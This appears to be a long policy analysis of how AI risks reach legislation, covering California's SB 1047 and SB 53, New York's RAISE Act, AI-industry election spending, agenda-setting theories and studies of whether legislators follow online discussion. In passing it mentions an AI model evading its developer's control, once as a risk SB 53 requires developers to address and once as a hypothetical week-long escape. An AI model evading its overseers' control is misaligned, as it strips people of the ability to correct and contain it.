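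Senator Scott Wiener published an outline, SB 294, in September 2023. His office says in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that he had already consulted experts, including the Alignment Research Center, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano founded. Wiener says he texted a link to the outline to investors and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and got very little response. Before introducing the full bill in February 2024, he sent a draft to several people who later opposed it, some of whom told him it looked reasonable.

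For about three months after that, Wiener says, there was almost no discussion of the bill. Then a few large accounts that favour faster AI development "had a meltdown about it on Twitter". He has a motive to tell the story this way, because opponents accused him of drafting the bill in secret. But an opponents' newsletter, From the New World, gives similar timing. In an issue from around the start of summer 2024, it dates its first warning to two months earlier.

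Lobbyists on both sides were working on the bill before the argument over it reached most people's social media feeds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, which considered the bill in early April, listed the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents. It also named three co-sponsors, organisations that formally back a bill and help to shape it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

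The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and most of the controversy came afterwards. Slashdot's *California AI Bill Sparks Backlash from Silicon Valley Giants* relays a story from early June that describes the backlash as a response to a bill the Senate had passed the month before. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill, and more than 140 start-ups signed it. By mid-July, discussion and lobbying had reached "a crescendo", according to Fortune (2024).

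Posts about SB 1047 did not put the risk on California's agenda, because Wiener had published his outline more than seven months before the uproar. Earlier publicity may still have played a part. Wiener attended the salons in 2023, when AI was already in the news, and the publicity may have made him more willing to listen. The order of events can't rule that out, but it does show that he got the idea for a bill, and much of its content, from people he met in person.

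The online campaign had more effect on the bill's text. After it began, Wiener changed the shutdown requirement and the treatment of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He says the open-source community's objections were a major reason. But most of the people driving the campaign were investors, founders and engineers, so this was also a case of elites amplifying an issue.

It is uncertain whether the campaign also killed the bill. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 in late August, despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian members of Congress also urged the state to reject it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His stated reason was that it singled out the largest models without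 considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

Astral Codex Ten doubts this explanation, arguing that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz drew most of the attention on Twitter but less visible opponents had more influence. One was Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. This account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side and says only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill, so it is weak evidence about Newsom's motives.

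Voters seem to have favoured the bill. Californians backed it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. Wiener remembers support closer to 80%, but concedes that his constituents cared less about the subject than about housing or health care. Culpepper's theory, which concerns that kind of salience, would predict what happened, since a governor can safely disappoint a majority that isn't paying attention.

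The theory explains the Senate vote less well. Industry groups opposed the bill while it was obscure, when they should have been at their strongest, but only one senator voted their way. Wiener suspects that many opponents had not focused on the bill or assumed it would die. That may be true, but if insiders' influence is used to explain both the 32–1 vote and the veto, the theory could explain any outcome unless it rules some out. A bill on a technical risk would count against the theory if it began with a mass online campaign or passed over the united objections of experts and companies, but SB 1047 did neither.

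### What passed in California and New York

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative. According to Wiener, two of the group's leaders had opposed the bill and one had been more sympathetic. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with the two least controversial parts of the old bill, a public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers. He added more provisions after the group published its recommendations. Newsom signed the resulting bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

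SB 1047 would have made developers liable if they neglected safety and something went badly wrong. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. Those policies must cover, among other dangers, a model evading its developer's control. Senator Scott Wiener's office says the law "codifies" voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The insider view predicts this sort of compromise, in which a technical risk becomes law in a form the companies can accept.

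Some of what opponents defeated in 2024 has since returned. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 left out. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed a similar course. Its sponsors were Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, and Alex Bores, an Assembly member who had trained as a computer scientist and worked in the technology industry. They introduced it in March 2025 and borrowed from SB 1047, so they did not need a new wave of public concern to start. The legislature passed it in June. Technology companies and trade groups then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from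 $10 million to $1 million.

In both states, a few legislators with technical advisers started the legislation, industry weakened it, and a law on the most advanced models still passed. The governors made the final decision on how strong the law would be, and the companies focused much of their effort on them.

### Election money

Part of the industry had turned to elections before Newsom and Hochul signed these laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation, began in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The committee said that its whole network, including nonprofit groups, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Its filings with the Federal Election Commission show about $51 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million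 each, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports. Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were also major donors.

Organised interests include supporters of regulation as well as its industry opponents. Public First Action, a nonprofit with three associated super PACs, announced that it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) posted. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million and in April was the only donor the group had publicly named. By late June, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million, against their opponents' $22 million, according to a count that Fortune (2026) cites.

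The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Bores was running for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of campaign filings for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores lost in June, but one defeat in a primary with several other issues is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) observed that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

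The AI industry did poorly in the November elections. AI super PACs lost their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November, and $74.7 million of their money had gone to the losing side and $28.3 million to the winning side. In a later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), she noted that the groups’ unbeaten record in safe seats meant little because those candidates would have won anyway.

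The combined figures probably reflect cryptocurrency money more than AI money. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by then and still had $34 million across its network.

Groups that lose an election can also still influence legislators. A legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary might hesitate to sponsor another bill like the RAISE Act, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write. According to the article that Lieu's office posted, cryptocurrency companies got a major law on stablecoins after spending heavily on an earlier election. That helps explain why AI companies copied the tactic, although it does not prove that the spending caused the law.

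If Culpepper is right that lobbying is most effective when few people are watching, television advertising may work against the groups that pay for it, because it attracts attention. Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

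## The view that events and institutions decide

On this view, social media posts and well-connected experts can help turn an AI risk into law only when an event has made the risk hard to ignore, somebody has already written a workable bill, and the leaders who control the legislature want to pass it. These conditions rarely coincide, so most scares produce no law.

American gun policy illustrates the argument. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a primary school in Newtown, Connecticut. President Obama campaigned for background checks on more gun sales, and around 90% of the public supported them in polls. The following April the proposal won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. In May 2022 another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and a month later Congress passed a gun law with 65 votes in the Senate.

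Both shootings dominated the news and social media for weeks. But Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, opposed the bill in 2013 and backed the negotiations in 2022, and the 2022 negotiators settled for much less. Those differences explain the two outcomes better than the amount of attention does.

### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known version of this view is in the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, which rejects the idea that people find a problem, look for solutions and then choose one. Under this model, organisations also contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

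Kingdon described three largely separate streams of activity, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a brief opportunity for policy entrepreneurs to join the three. These are people who invest their own time and resources in promoting a proposal.

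Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that a solution may have to exist before policymakers notice the problem, because attention often shifts to something else before anyone can develop one. They add that many opportunities to change policy arise, but most pass before anyone can use them.

On this theory, a viral AI scare could create an opportunity to pass a law but would have little influence on which law passed. Legislators would use a proposal that had already been drafted, even if it fitted the scare badly. For sexual deepfakes, senators had a 2022 law to build on. For loss of oversight, members of Congress could now copy California's or New York's law or take up the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so they lack willing leaders rather than a text. An opportunity can also arise without a scare, since an election may remove the person who was blocking a bill.

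### Which events count

Kingdon applied the term "focusing event" to disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's own experiences. Birkland (2018), a political scientist who studies disasters, argues that this was too broad. He limits the term to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies have no chance to prepare their response.

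Few AI scares meet this definition. The Grok scandal comes close, because the victims were identifiable and the images appeared in public. But a chatbot's part in a suicide often becomes known only when the family sues months later. An open letter or a researcher's resignation is a warning of harm that has not happened yet.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, public anger at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Congress also had plenty of proposals left from those years of argument. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

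An AI system that evaded its developer's controls for a week without doing visible damage would resemble Three Mile Island more than the oil spill, and would probably lead to hearings and a long argument. The comparison is loose, though, because focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, as Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) stress in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*.

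An event can even help the side that seems to have lost the argument. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found that state legislatures considered 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled. The data covered more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from 1990 to 2014, according to a separate account by Poliquin. The researchers found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, although individual states sometimes did tighten theirs, as California did after a 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, which The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting* notes.

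The shootings produced more bills, but the party in power determined which kind became law. A frightening AI incident could likewise lead one legislature to restrict developers and another to subsidise them so that a rival country doesn't get ahead.

### When attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public concern about a domestic problem usually follows a five-stage cycle. At first only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realise that solving the problem would be expensive and require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the present arrangements. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it got before the cycle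 began.

Downs expected this pattern when a problem hurts a minority, its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and the problem is not exciting in itself. Chatbot harm to children fits reasonably well, since few families suffer it and millions of people enjoy the products. Loss of oversight fits less well because it has hardly any victims yet, so it may still be in Downs's first stage.

If Downs is right, legislators have only a short time to act after a viral AI scare before people start to consider the burdens of a solution. A bill that places little burden on most people, such as the Take It Down Act, can pass in that time. A licensing system for AI developers would take much longer to pass, and its burdens would become clear while Congress was still debating it.

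Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or other body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Activity was highest when public concern peaked or soon afterwards. In the five areas where the paper compared the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

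These results suggest that a brief period of public concern can have lasting effects, because the agencies it produces outlive it. But reorganising an agency does not necessarily change policy. Counts by decade also cannot separate the effects of public concern from the effects of whatever caused it. For example, the Second World War both worried the public and led to the creation of defence agencies, so public worry alone does not explain those agencies.

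### Long stability and sudden change

Downs described how attention rises and falls. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that a small group of officials, legislators and companies often controls an issue. Its control depends on a favourable "policy image", a widely shared idea of what the issue is about. Critics can break that control by spreading a different image and taking the issue to another venue, such as a court or a different committee. Success in one venue makes the new image more believable, which helps critics in the next.

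Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s most Americans associated it with progress, and a specialised agency and a single congressional committee controlled it. Critics then portrayed it as dangerous and took their case to the courts, state regulators and other committees. They had won much of the argument before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Baumgartner and Jones later found the same pattern in government budgets. Most yearly changes in spending are tiny and a few are enormous, with fewer moderate changes than in a bell curve. Jones and other colleagues found that the pattern grows more extreme as action becomes harder to take, so it is stronger for laws and budgets than for hearings.

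On this account, most viral AI scares change nothing because institutions deal with them through their usual procedures. Occasionally one leads to a far larger change than it would justify alone, because earlier scares have weakened the existing arrangement. The size of a scare would therefore be a poor guide to its effect. Researchers who look for new bills in the weeks after each burst of posts could also miss the influence of attention that built up over years. The theory fits AI imperfectly, though, because no group has had long-established control of AI policy that scares could weaken.

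### The points at which a bill can stop

A popular bill can still fail at any of several points, and public attention has more effect at some of them than at others.

| Stopping point | How a bill gets past it | Effect of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | The chair schedules a markup | Weak, because inaction leaves no vote to criticise |
| House floor schedule | Majority leaders schedule a vote, or 218 members sign a petition to force one | Usually weak, occasionally strong |
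| Senate floor | No senator objects, or 60 vote to end debate | Strong if nobody organised opposes the bill, weak if the parties are divided |
| Veto | The president signs, or two-thirds of each chamber override | Depends on whether the president's own voters care |

Attention works best when a named politician has to take a public position that voters can easily understand. A senator who blocks a bill against fake nudes of schoolgirls has to explain why, but a committee chair who never schedules the bill can say that the committee was busy, and few voters know who the chair is.

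This helps explain the DEFIANCE Act's record in 2024. No senator wanted to be the one to object, while House leaders could let the bill lapse without opposing it in public.

Public attention can occasionally force a vote that House leaders don't want to schedule. In the autumn of 2025, the Speaker resisted a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but House members used a petition to force one. Once the vote was unavoidable, the bill passed by 427 votes to 1. Such petitions rarely succeed, however, and this one needed 218 members to sign it and followed years of public interest in the files.

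The 60-vote rule is harder to overcome when the parties disagree, because each senator answers to different voters. If a viral post angers only one party's supporters, it adds no votes from the other party, whose votes the bill needs. A veto depends on one person, who can reject a popular bill if few voters care much about it, as Newsom did with SB 1047.

### What fills state agendas

State legislatures have fewer of these obstacles, and most AI legislation comes from them. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 that were clearly about AI. They used a language model to classify the bills and had people check the results. They classed 61.7% as regulatory and one in four as purely procedural, meaning the bill only sets up a task force, a study or a report. The remaining 13% or so promote AI.

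A count of bills exaggerates how much legislators are trying to do, because some bills only create task forces, which are an easy way to respond to a scare without choosing a policy. But a task force can produce a proposal that legislators use later, when a bill has a better chance of passing, as Newsom's expert group partly did for SB 53.

Less contentious bills also pass more often. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, tracked 386 bills from the 2025 sessions. By October, 38.6% of the bills on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. Bills to protect individuals had the lowest rate. The researchers suspect that governance bills do well because they set up ordinary structures that both parties accept, but did not test this.

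In an earlier count of the 2025 bills, the same team found more on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material than on any other subject, but found that none of these had yet become law. The second finding is doubtful, because New Jersey made malicious deepfakes a crime that April. Still, the subject with the most bills is not necessarily the one on which states pass the most laws.

The number of AI bills has risen in bursts, but researchers disagree about when. CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, based on a tracker that Langehennig and Roney built at the University of Denver, counts 64 bills mainly about AI in 2022 and 328 in 2023, and links the jump to ChatGPT. VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, counts 132 bills in 2023 and 470 in 2024, which puts the biggest jump a year later. Any claim that one event set off the surge therefore depends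 partly on the choice of count.

The economy may matter too. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65% lower odds of a state passing its first AI law in a given year, and each additional point of inflation with about 92% lower odds. States also introduced fewer AI bills when unemployment was high. The researchers suggest that legislators did not want to seem preoccupied with a technology that voters blamed for destroying jobs.

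If so, whether an AI risk becomes law depends partly on conditions unrelated to the risk or to posts about it. But the evidence is weak. Inflation was measured nationally, so the study has only one inflation figure for each year, and any other nationwide change could account for the result. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short. Parinandi himself called the study "already dated" in a 2025 podcast interview, the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*.

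The relationship may also have changed since then. Voters who worry about prices now have a reason to want laws on AI, because many of them blame data centres for their electricity bills. In the same interview, Parinandi said states were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem", despite public talk of human extinction, and attributed this to the influence of large companies.

### Whether wider attention can make a bill harder to pass

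The publicity that a bill's supporters usually want also reaches its opponents, and legislators can learn from it which side their party is on.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state AI policy becomes partisan. They surveyed 129 legislators' offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced the history of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. The parties began close together, as 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation. Only about 2% of the invited offices took part, so these figures are rough.

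The four case studies show how a bill can gain or lose support from the other party. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bail industry, which such software threatens, had helped draft the bill. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and met resistance. They then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and asked only that the public be able to inspect it, and the bill passed unanimously.

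In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. But a small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires.

In Colorado, ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took opposite sides on a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes, even though it was a stricter kind of regulation. Six academics spoke or wrote in its favour, the users of the technology were divided, and the bill covered schools as well as the police.

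Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible partisan triggers from these cases: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. They call choosing the policy area "subsystem shopping", because supporters can look for one where the parties aren't already fighting. They also suggest that a vague description of the problem can help a first bill pass.

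When a scare goes viral, a bill's supporters lose much of their say over how the problem is defined. Millions of people define it instead, and some will connect it to an old conflict over race, policing or free speech. The study doesn't test this directly. None of its four case histories centers on a viral post, and all four bills became law, so comparing them cannot show that partisanship stops bills.

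Votes on AI became more partisan as the subject grew more prominent. Parinandi and colleagues found that state legislators' votes on AI bills at first divided less along party lines than other votes, but slightly more by 2022. However, they studied only 32 roll calls and made no claim about the cause.

How much partisanship matters depends on the legislature's rules. Colorado's insurance bill passed without Republican support because Democrats had a majority. The same split in the US Senate would have blocked it. Attention also doesn't always divide the parties. The Take It Down Act was well known and passed the House almost unanimously, because neither party had a reason to defend the conduct it banned. Attention is most likely to hurt a bill when the parties already disagree about the issue and the bill needs votes from both.

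### What would count against these theories

Kingdon's framework is popular because its concepts fit almost any case. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) considers this a weakness too, and he thinks most scholars apply the framework superficially. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 studies, which found that researchers defined the same terms differently. Researchers can say that a window was open if a law passes and closed if it fails.

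The theory can become circular when it is used to explain why a bill failed. For example, a defender can say that the DEFIANCE Act failed in 2024 because House leaders were unwilling to pass it, but this is circular if the only evidence of their unwillingness is that they held no vote.

To avoid this, researchers would have to record the conditions at the time of each scare, before they know the outcome: whether identifiable people had suffered harm, whether a drafted bill existed, and whether the relevant chair and floor leaders had said they wanted to pass it. If bills became law just as often when one of these conditions was missing, the view would be wrong. It would also be evidence against the view if a viral warning with no victims and no existing draft led to a law within weeks, over a committee chair's objections.

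A subtler test would compare scares in which all the conditions were equally favourable. If the scares that drew more posts consistently led to more laws, online attention would have an effect of its own.

The European ban on nudification apps counts slightly against Kingdon, because lawmakers seem to have written it in response to the Grok scandal rather than beforehand. But they could write it quickly because a suitable law was already under negotiation.

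State legislators' interest in AI has not faded, which is a difficulty for Downs's theory. CAID counts 657 bills mainly about AI in 2025, twice as many as in 2023. His theory could still hold if individual risks come and go while AI as a whole stays prominent, but then counts for each risk must show the cycle. Baumgartner and Jones expect long periods without change followed by large jumps, so their theory would fail if laws on each risk rose and fell with the number of posts about it.

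## Do legislators follow online discussion or lead it?

The three views differ on timing. If online attention leads, ordinary users should post about an AI risk before legislators do. If insiders decide, users should often post after legislators, and if both groups are reacting to an event, they should post at about the same time. Posts are timestamped, so researchers can check who tends to post first. They have done this for Congress, state legislatures and Swiss politicians, and Schiff has done it for AI.

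### How a lead-lag test works

To test whether legislators follow online discussion, it is better to check whether the public's posts yesterday help predict Congress's posts today, after accounting for Congress's own posts yesterday, than to compare the dates when each group's posts peaked. A senator who posted about deepfakes yesterday is likely to post about them again today, whatever the public does, so comparing peaks is misleading even with daily totals. Monthly totals are less useful than daily ones because if the public and Congress both post more about deepfakes in March than in February, the totals can't show which group started it.

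The usual method is vector autoregression, or VAR. With two groups and one day of history, the equation for Congress is:

*C*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + *b* × *C*<sub>t−1</sub> + *c* × *P*<sub>t−1</sub> + *e*<sub>t</sub>

Here *C*<sub>t</sub> is the share of Congress's posts that concern the issue on day *t*, and *P*<sub>t−1</sub> is the public's share the day before. *b* measures how much Congress's own earlier posts contribute to the prediction, *c* measures how much the public's earlier posts add to it, *a* is a constant and *e*<sub>t</sub> is the prediction error. A matching equation predicts the public's share. If *c* is clearly above zero and the matching number in that equation is not, the public leads. If both are above zero, each group follows the other to some extent.

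Each earlier period in the equation is called a lag, so a model with seven daily lags has a separate term for each of the past seven days. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, and researchers therefore calculate an impulse response, the predicted effect over time of a sudden burst of attention from one group.

As an invented example, let *b* be 0.5 and *c* be 0.2, and suppose that the public's share of attention each day includes half of its own share from the day before and a tenth of Congress's. A one-day shock then raises the public's share by 10 percentage points. The next day, Congress's share is 2 points above its starting level. It is still 2 points above on the second day, with 1 point carried over from Congress's own attention and 1 point coming from the public's remaining interest. On the third day it is about 1.5 points above, which brings the cumulative response to about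 5.5 points.

Economists call this kind of prediction "Granger causality", a misleading name because one event can come before another without causing it. For example, an advocacy group might learn on Monday that a senator will introduce a bill on Thursday, and ask its members to post about the subject on Tuesday. The posts would come before the bill even though the plan to introduce it had caused them. The public will also seem to lead if the public and congressional offices react to the same news story, but the offices react more slowly. A randomised experiment avoids these problems, and the next section discusses one in which researchers sent expert information to legislators.

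### Members of Congress and their supporters

The best-known test on Congress is by Barberá and colleagues, who compared about 650,000 tweets that members posted in 2013 and 2014 with about 45 million tweets from four groups of users. To represent the general public, they generated random account numbers and kept about 25,000 that belonged to people in the United States. The second group, which they called the attentive public, was a sample of 10,000 people who followed at least one of five large news outlets. The last two groups were samples of 10,000 supporters of each party, defined as people who followed at least three of that party's members of Congress and none of the other party's.

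The researchers sorted the tweets with a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together. It produced 100 topics from the members' tweets. The researchers dropped topics that weren't political, such as Valentine's Day, and merged some that overlapped. They merged two topics on the 2013 government shutdown, for which Republicans and Democrats used different words, because treating them as separate issues would have exaggerated how closely each party tracked its own supporters. The final list had 46 issues, none of them AI.

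The main analysis drew its topics from what members of Congress said, so it could not include an issue that users discussed and Congress ignored. The results were similar when the researchers drew the topics from everyone's tweets. Still, this design is likely to miss a risk that Congress is neglecting.

The VAR had seven daily lags and included both parties in Congress, the four groups of users and 36 large news outlets. The table gives the predicted response when a group's attention to an issue rises from zero to 10% for one day. The numbers are percentage points of members' attention, added up over the following 15 days.

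| Group whose attention rises | Response of Democrats in Congress | Response of Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | about 3 | 2 |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 | about 3 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Members responded most to their own supporters, and they followed more than they led. When Republican members raised their attention to an issue by 10 points, Republican supporters raised theirs by only 1.25 points, less than half as much as members did when supporters' attention rose by 10 points. But members make large shifts in attention more often, because they spend much more of their time on politics than users do.

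Barberá and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of members following the general public. The table suggests a slightly different reading, since members' response to the general public is at least half as large as their response to supporters. The general public matters little in practice because it rarely discusses politics, so a 10-point rise hardly ever happens. A viral AI harm could cause such a rise, and the model would then predict a noticeable response, but that is an extrapolation because the model averages over 46 mostly ordinary political issues.

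When the researchers ran a separate model for each issue, members responded more strongly to their supporters on issues that those supporters discussed often. Democrats, for example, followed their supporters closely on health care and gun violence. Members' responses to the general public showed no such pattern, though members paid slightly more attention to the general public in 2014, an election year, than in 2013.

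News outlets' attention predicted the attention of members of Congress better than the reverse, and the outlets followed party supporters more than the general public. Some of the supporters' influence may therefore reach Congress through the press, which is consistent with the argument for the online-attention view.

The study is weaker evidence about social media than it first appears. The researchers used tweets to measure what people cared about, and said explicitly that they were not testing whether Twitter was a useful tool for setting the agenda. A supporter who tweets about gun violence may also phone the office, answer polls and attend meetings, and members could be responding to any of these without reading a tweet.

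The researchers also left out retweets so that copies of the same message would not inflate the correlations. This was sensible for their purpose, but posts go viral through retweets. A message that a thousand users in the sample retweeted without comment would have counted as one tweet at most. The study is therefore better evidence of how many people were writing about an issue than of the effect of posts going viral.

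### State legislators and Swiss politicians

Most American AI laws come from the states, so it matters whether state legislators behave the same way. In *Bottom Up?*, Casas, Stuhler and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. State legislators followed the lead of both the public in their own states and members of Congress. Regional news outlets had a more moderate influence.

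CSMaP, the New York University research centre behind the study, reports in *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) that the members of the public with the most influence were partisans who followed state politics closely. This resembles the result for Congress. Neither presidents nor national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had a substantial effect.

This suggests that talk in Congress can matter even when Congress passes nothing, because state legislators may take up the same subject. This is less clearly true of AI, where members of Congress may now be taking their ideas from the states.

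The evidence from Switzerland is less one-sided. In *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2021) used the same VAR design to study four issues in 2018 and 2019: the environment, gender equality, immigration and relations with Europe. They compared 2.78 million newspaper articles, 210,000 tweets by politicians and about 6,500 tweets by parties.

For the most part, parties, newspapers and politicians each followed the others about as much as they led them. When politicians tweeted more about the environment, newspapers published more about it, and the reverse effect was about the same size. The hypothesis had been that parties would lead both newspapers and politicians, and that newspapers would lead politicians.

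Parties led newspapers on the environment. A 10-point rise in the parties' attention to the issue was followed by a rise of about 3 points in the newspapers', an effect about two points larger than the reverse. Large school climate strikes were taking place at the time, and Gilardi and colleagues suggest that they made newspapers more responsive to what parties said.

That explanation is plausible, but the result could also be a fluke. The researchers made twelve such comparisons, one for each pair of groups on each issue. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold would be about 46%.

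The Swiss study tested whether politicians lead or follow newspapers and parties. It had no sample of ordinary users, so it does not contradict the American studies. Only 15% of Swiss survey respondents said they paid attention to political news on social media during the 2019 campaign. The study does show that there may be no single answer to who leads. Politicians, parties and journalists read one another all day, and a burst of attention can pass back and forth among them several times in a week.

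### Tweets about AI, 2017 to 2019

Schiff asked the same question about AI. He used the 1,477 congressional tweets and 4.9 million public tweets described earlier, all of the public ones with the hashtag #AI, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fewer than half of the members of Congress in his data ever tweeted about AI, and only 42 did so ten or more times in three years.

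His main result is that Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public posted more than usual. One standard deviation more public posting, a measure of how far a typical week is from the average, went with 1.49 additional tweets about AI from Congress that week, a 22.4% increase over the base of 6.66. The p-value was 0.003, which means that a result this large would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated.

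The percentage sounds more impressive than the increase itself, which is about three tweets every two weeks from the whole of Congress. The percentage also depends on the base used. If the 1,477 tweets were spread evenly over three years, they would average about 9.4 a week, and the increase would be nearer 16%.

A more serious problem is that the 22.4% comes from comparing the two groups within the same week. Users and members of Congress tended to post about AI in the same weeks, but this doesn't show that users posted first. When Schiff used public posts from one, two or three weeks earlier instead, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. He argues that people respond to each other on Twitter within days, so a weekly lag would miss the response. He may be right, but weekly totals can't confirm it, and Congress tweeted too little about AI for a daily analysis.

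Schiff also points out that the relationship looks one-sided, since one standard deviation more posting by Congress went with only 2.4% more public tweets. But these percentages are a poor guide to who leads. If two groups' posts rise and fall together, each predicts the other about equally well. One or two tweets can raise Congress's count by a fifth, while a weekly total of 31,000 public tweets is probably much steadier. The same correlation can therefore produce a large percentage in one direction and a small one in the other. The p-values for the two directions were almost identical, at 0.003 and 0.002, as one would expect if both regressions reflected the same correlation.

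The better evidence on timing comes from Schiff's vector autoregression, which relates attention to AI from the public, Congress and the New York Times to all three groups' attention in the previous two weeks. The public accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's posting about AI, and the newspaper for another 4 to 5%. Congress and the newspaper accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation in the public's posting. These percentages partly depend on how the calculation assigns movements within the same week to one group or another, so they are not purely evidence about timing.

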